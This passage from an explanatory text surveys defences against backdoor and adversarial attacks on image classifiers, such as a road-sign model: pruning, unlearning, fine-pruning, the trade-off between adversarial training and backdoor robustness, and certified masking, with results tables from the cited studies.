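Once an inspector has found a backdoor, the developer can try to remove it without starting again. Pruning switches off the neurons that respond to the recovered patch. Fine-tuning means training the finished model a little further, either on clean images alone or on images that also teach it to ignore the patch. Wang, Yao and colleagues call the latter method unlearning. They took a tenth of the training data, added the recovered patch to a fifth of those images without changing the labels, and trained the model on them once. Their results for the road-sign model were:

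| Repair | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5% | 97.4% |
| Fine-tuning on clean images only | 92.0% | 95.7% |
| Pruning 30% of neurons in the second-to-last layer | about 91.5% | almost 0% |
| Unlearning with the recovered patch | 92.9% | 0.1% |

Fine-tuning on clean images hardly affected the backdoor, because training on clean images does not penalize the model's response to the white square. It also lowered clean accuracy slightly more than unlearning did, so most of the accuracy lost in unlearning probably comes from the brief extra training on a small sample rather than from removing the backdoor. Pruning the last convolutional layer instead worked better still, reducing the attack success rate to below 1% and accuracy by less than 0.8 points. The developer may have to try several layers to find the one where pruning works best.

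An older method, fine-pruning, doesn't need a recovered trigger. It removes neurons that contribute little on clean images, because some of them may serve the backdoor. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, compared it with other repairs for seven backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10. The average attack success rate was 97% before any repair and still 79% after fine-pruning. A method that trains the suspect model to imitate a fine-tuned copy of itself reduced the average to 8%, but lowered accuracy on clean images by about 6 points.

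### Does protection against one attack weaken the other?

Weng, Lee and Wu (2020) found in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* that adversarial training, which a developer might use to defend against stickers, can strengthen a backdoor if the training data is poisoned. They put a small patch on some correctly labelled training images, then trained one model normally and another on images with faint adversarial changes.

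| Images | Backdoor success, ordinary training | Backdoor success, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 17.2% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 64.1% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | 3.9% | 65.4% |

Their explanation follows from the theory of fragile features. Adversarial training discourages a model from using faint patterns that an attacker could easily reverse, so it relies more on visible ones, such as a bright patch that appears only on pictures of one class and therefore predicts the label well. This matters most when the labels are correct, because an ordinary model can then ignore the patch.

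The paper's NeurIPS meta-review (2020) called the idea of a general trade-off misleading and favored the narrower claim that robust models rely on different features and so more easily pick up triggers that agree with the label. Later experiments support this caution. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021), a backdoor that worked every time after ordinary training worked at most 5% of the time after adversarial training.

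Gao, Wu and colleagues showed that the result depends on which changes the model trains on. Like Weng and colleagues, they found that training on small changes to pixel values strengthened a patch backdoor, although very large changes weakened it. They then tried changes that distort shapes by shifting pixels slightly. Training on these distortions reduced the success of a patch trigger from 100% to 3%, probably because they break up the patch, and lowered clean accuracy from 94.8% to 84.2%. Random distortions that lowered accuracy about as much left a success rate of 45%, so the program had to search for harmful distortions.

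Training on images with shifted pixels did little against triggers blended faintly into the whole image, but training on changed pixel values worked well against them. A defender doesn't know which trigger to expect, so Gao, Wu and colleagues combined the two. Across the seven attacks on CIFAR-10, average backdoor success fell from 97% to 2%, but accuracy on clean images also fell, from 94% to 82%. A carmaker would be unlikely to accept such a loss, though it might be smaller for road signs, which are easier to classify than CIFAR-10 photographs. The researchers didn't test road signs or whether the combined training protects against stickers.

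Weng and colleagues report that two methods for finding poisoned training images were much less accurate with adversarially trained models, while repair with Neural Cleanse was more effective. On CIFAR-10, a complicated trigger still worked 39% of the time after Neural Cleanse had repaired an ordinary model, but only 1% of the time after it had repaired an adversarially trained one. The training method may not explain all of these differences, because the ordinary models had learned from wrong labels and the adversarially trained ones from correct labels.

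A developer can use a backdoor to defend against evasion. *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2024) describes earlier work in which the developer plants a "trapdoor" in the model. An attacker searching for an adversarial example tends to find this shortcut first, and the developer can recognise the example because it resembles the trapdoor.

Certified masking may protect better against both attacks, at least for small patches. PatchCleanser's proof doesn't depend on how the classifier was trained, so it also holds for a backdoored one. If a classifier labels a clean stop sign correctly under all 666 combinations of masks, a single trigger that fits under one mask can't change the final label. A standard sticky note is about a tenth as wide as a 76-centimetre stop sign, within the size that Saxena and colleagues certified. They didn't test backdoored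 models, so nobody knows how many signs could be certified with such a model, and the guarantee would not cover a trigger spread over the whole image.
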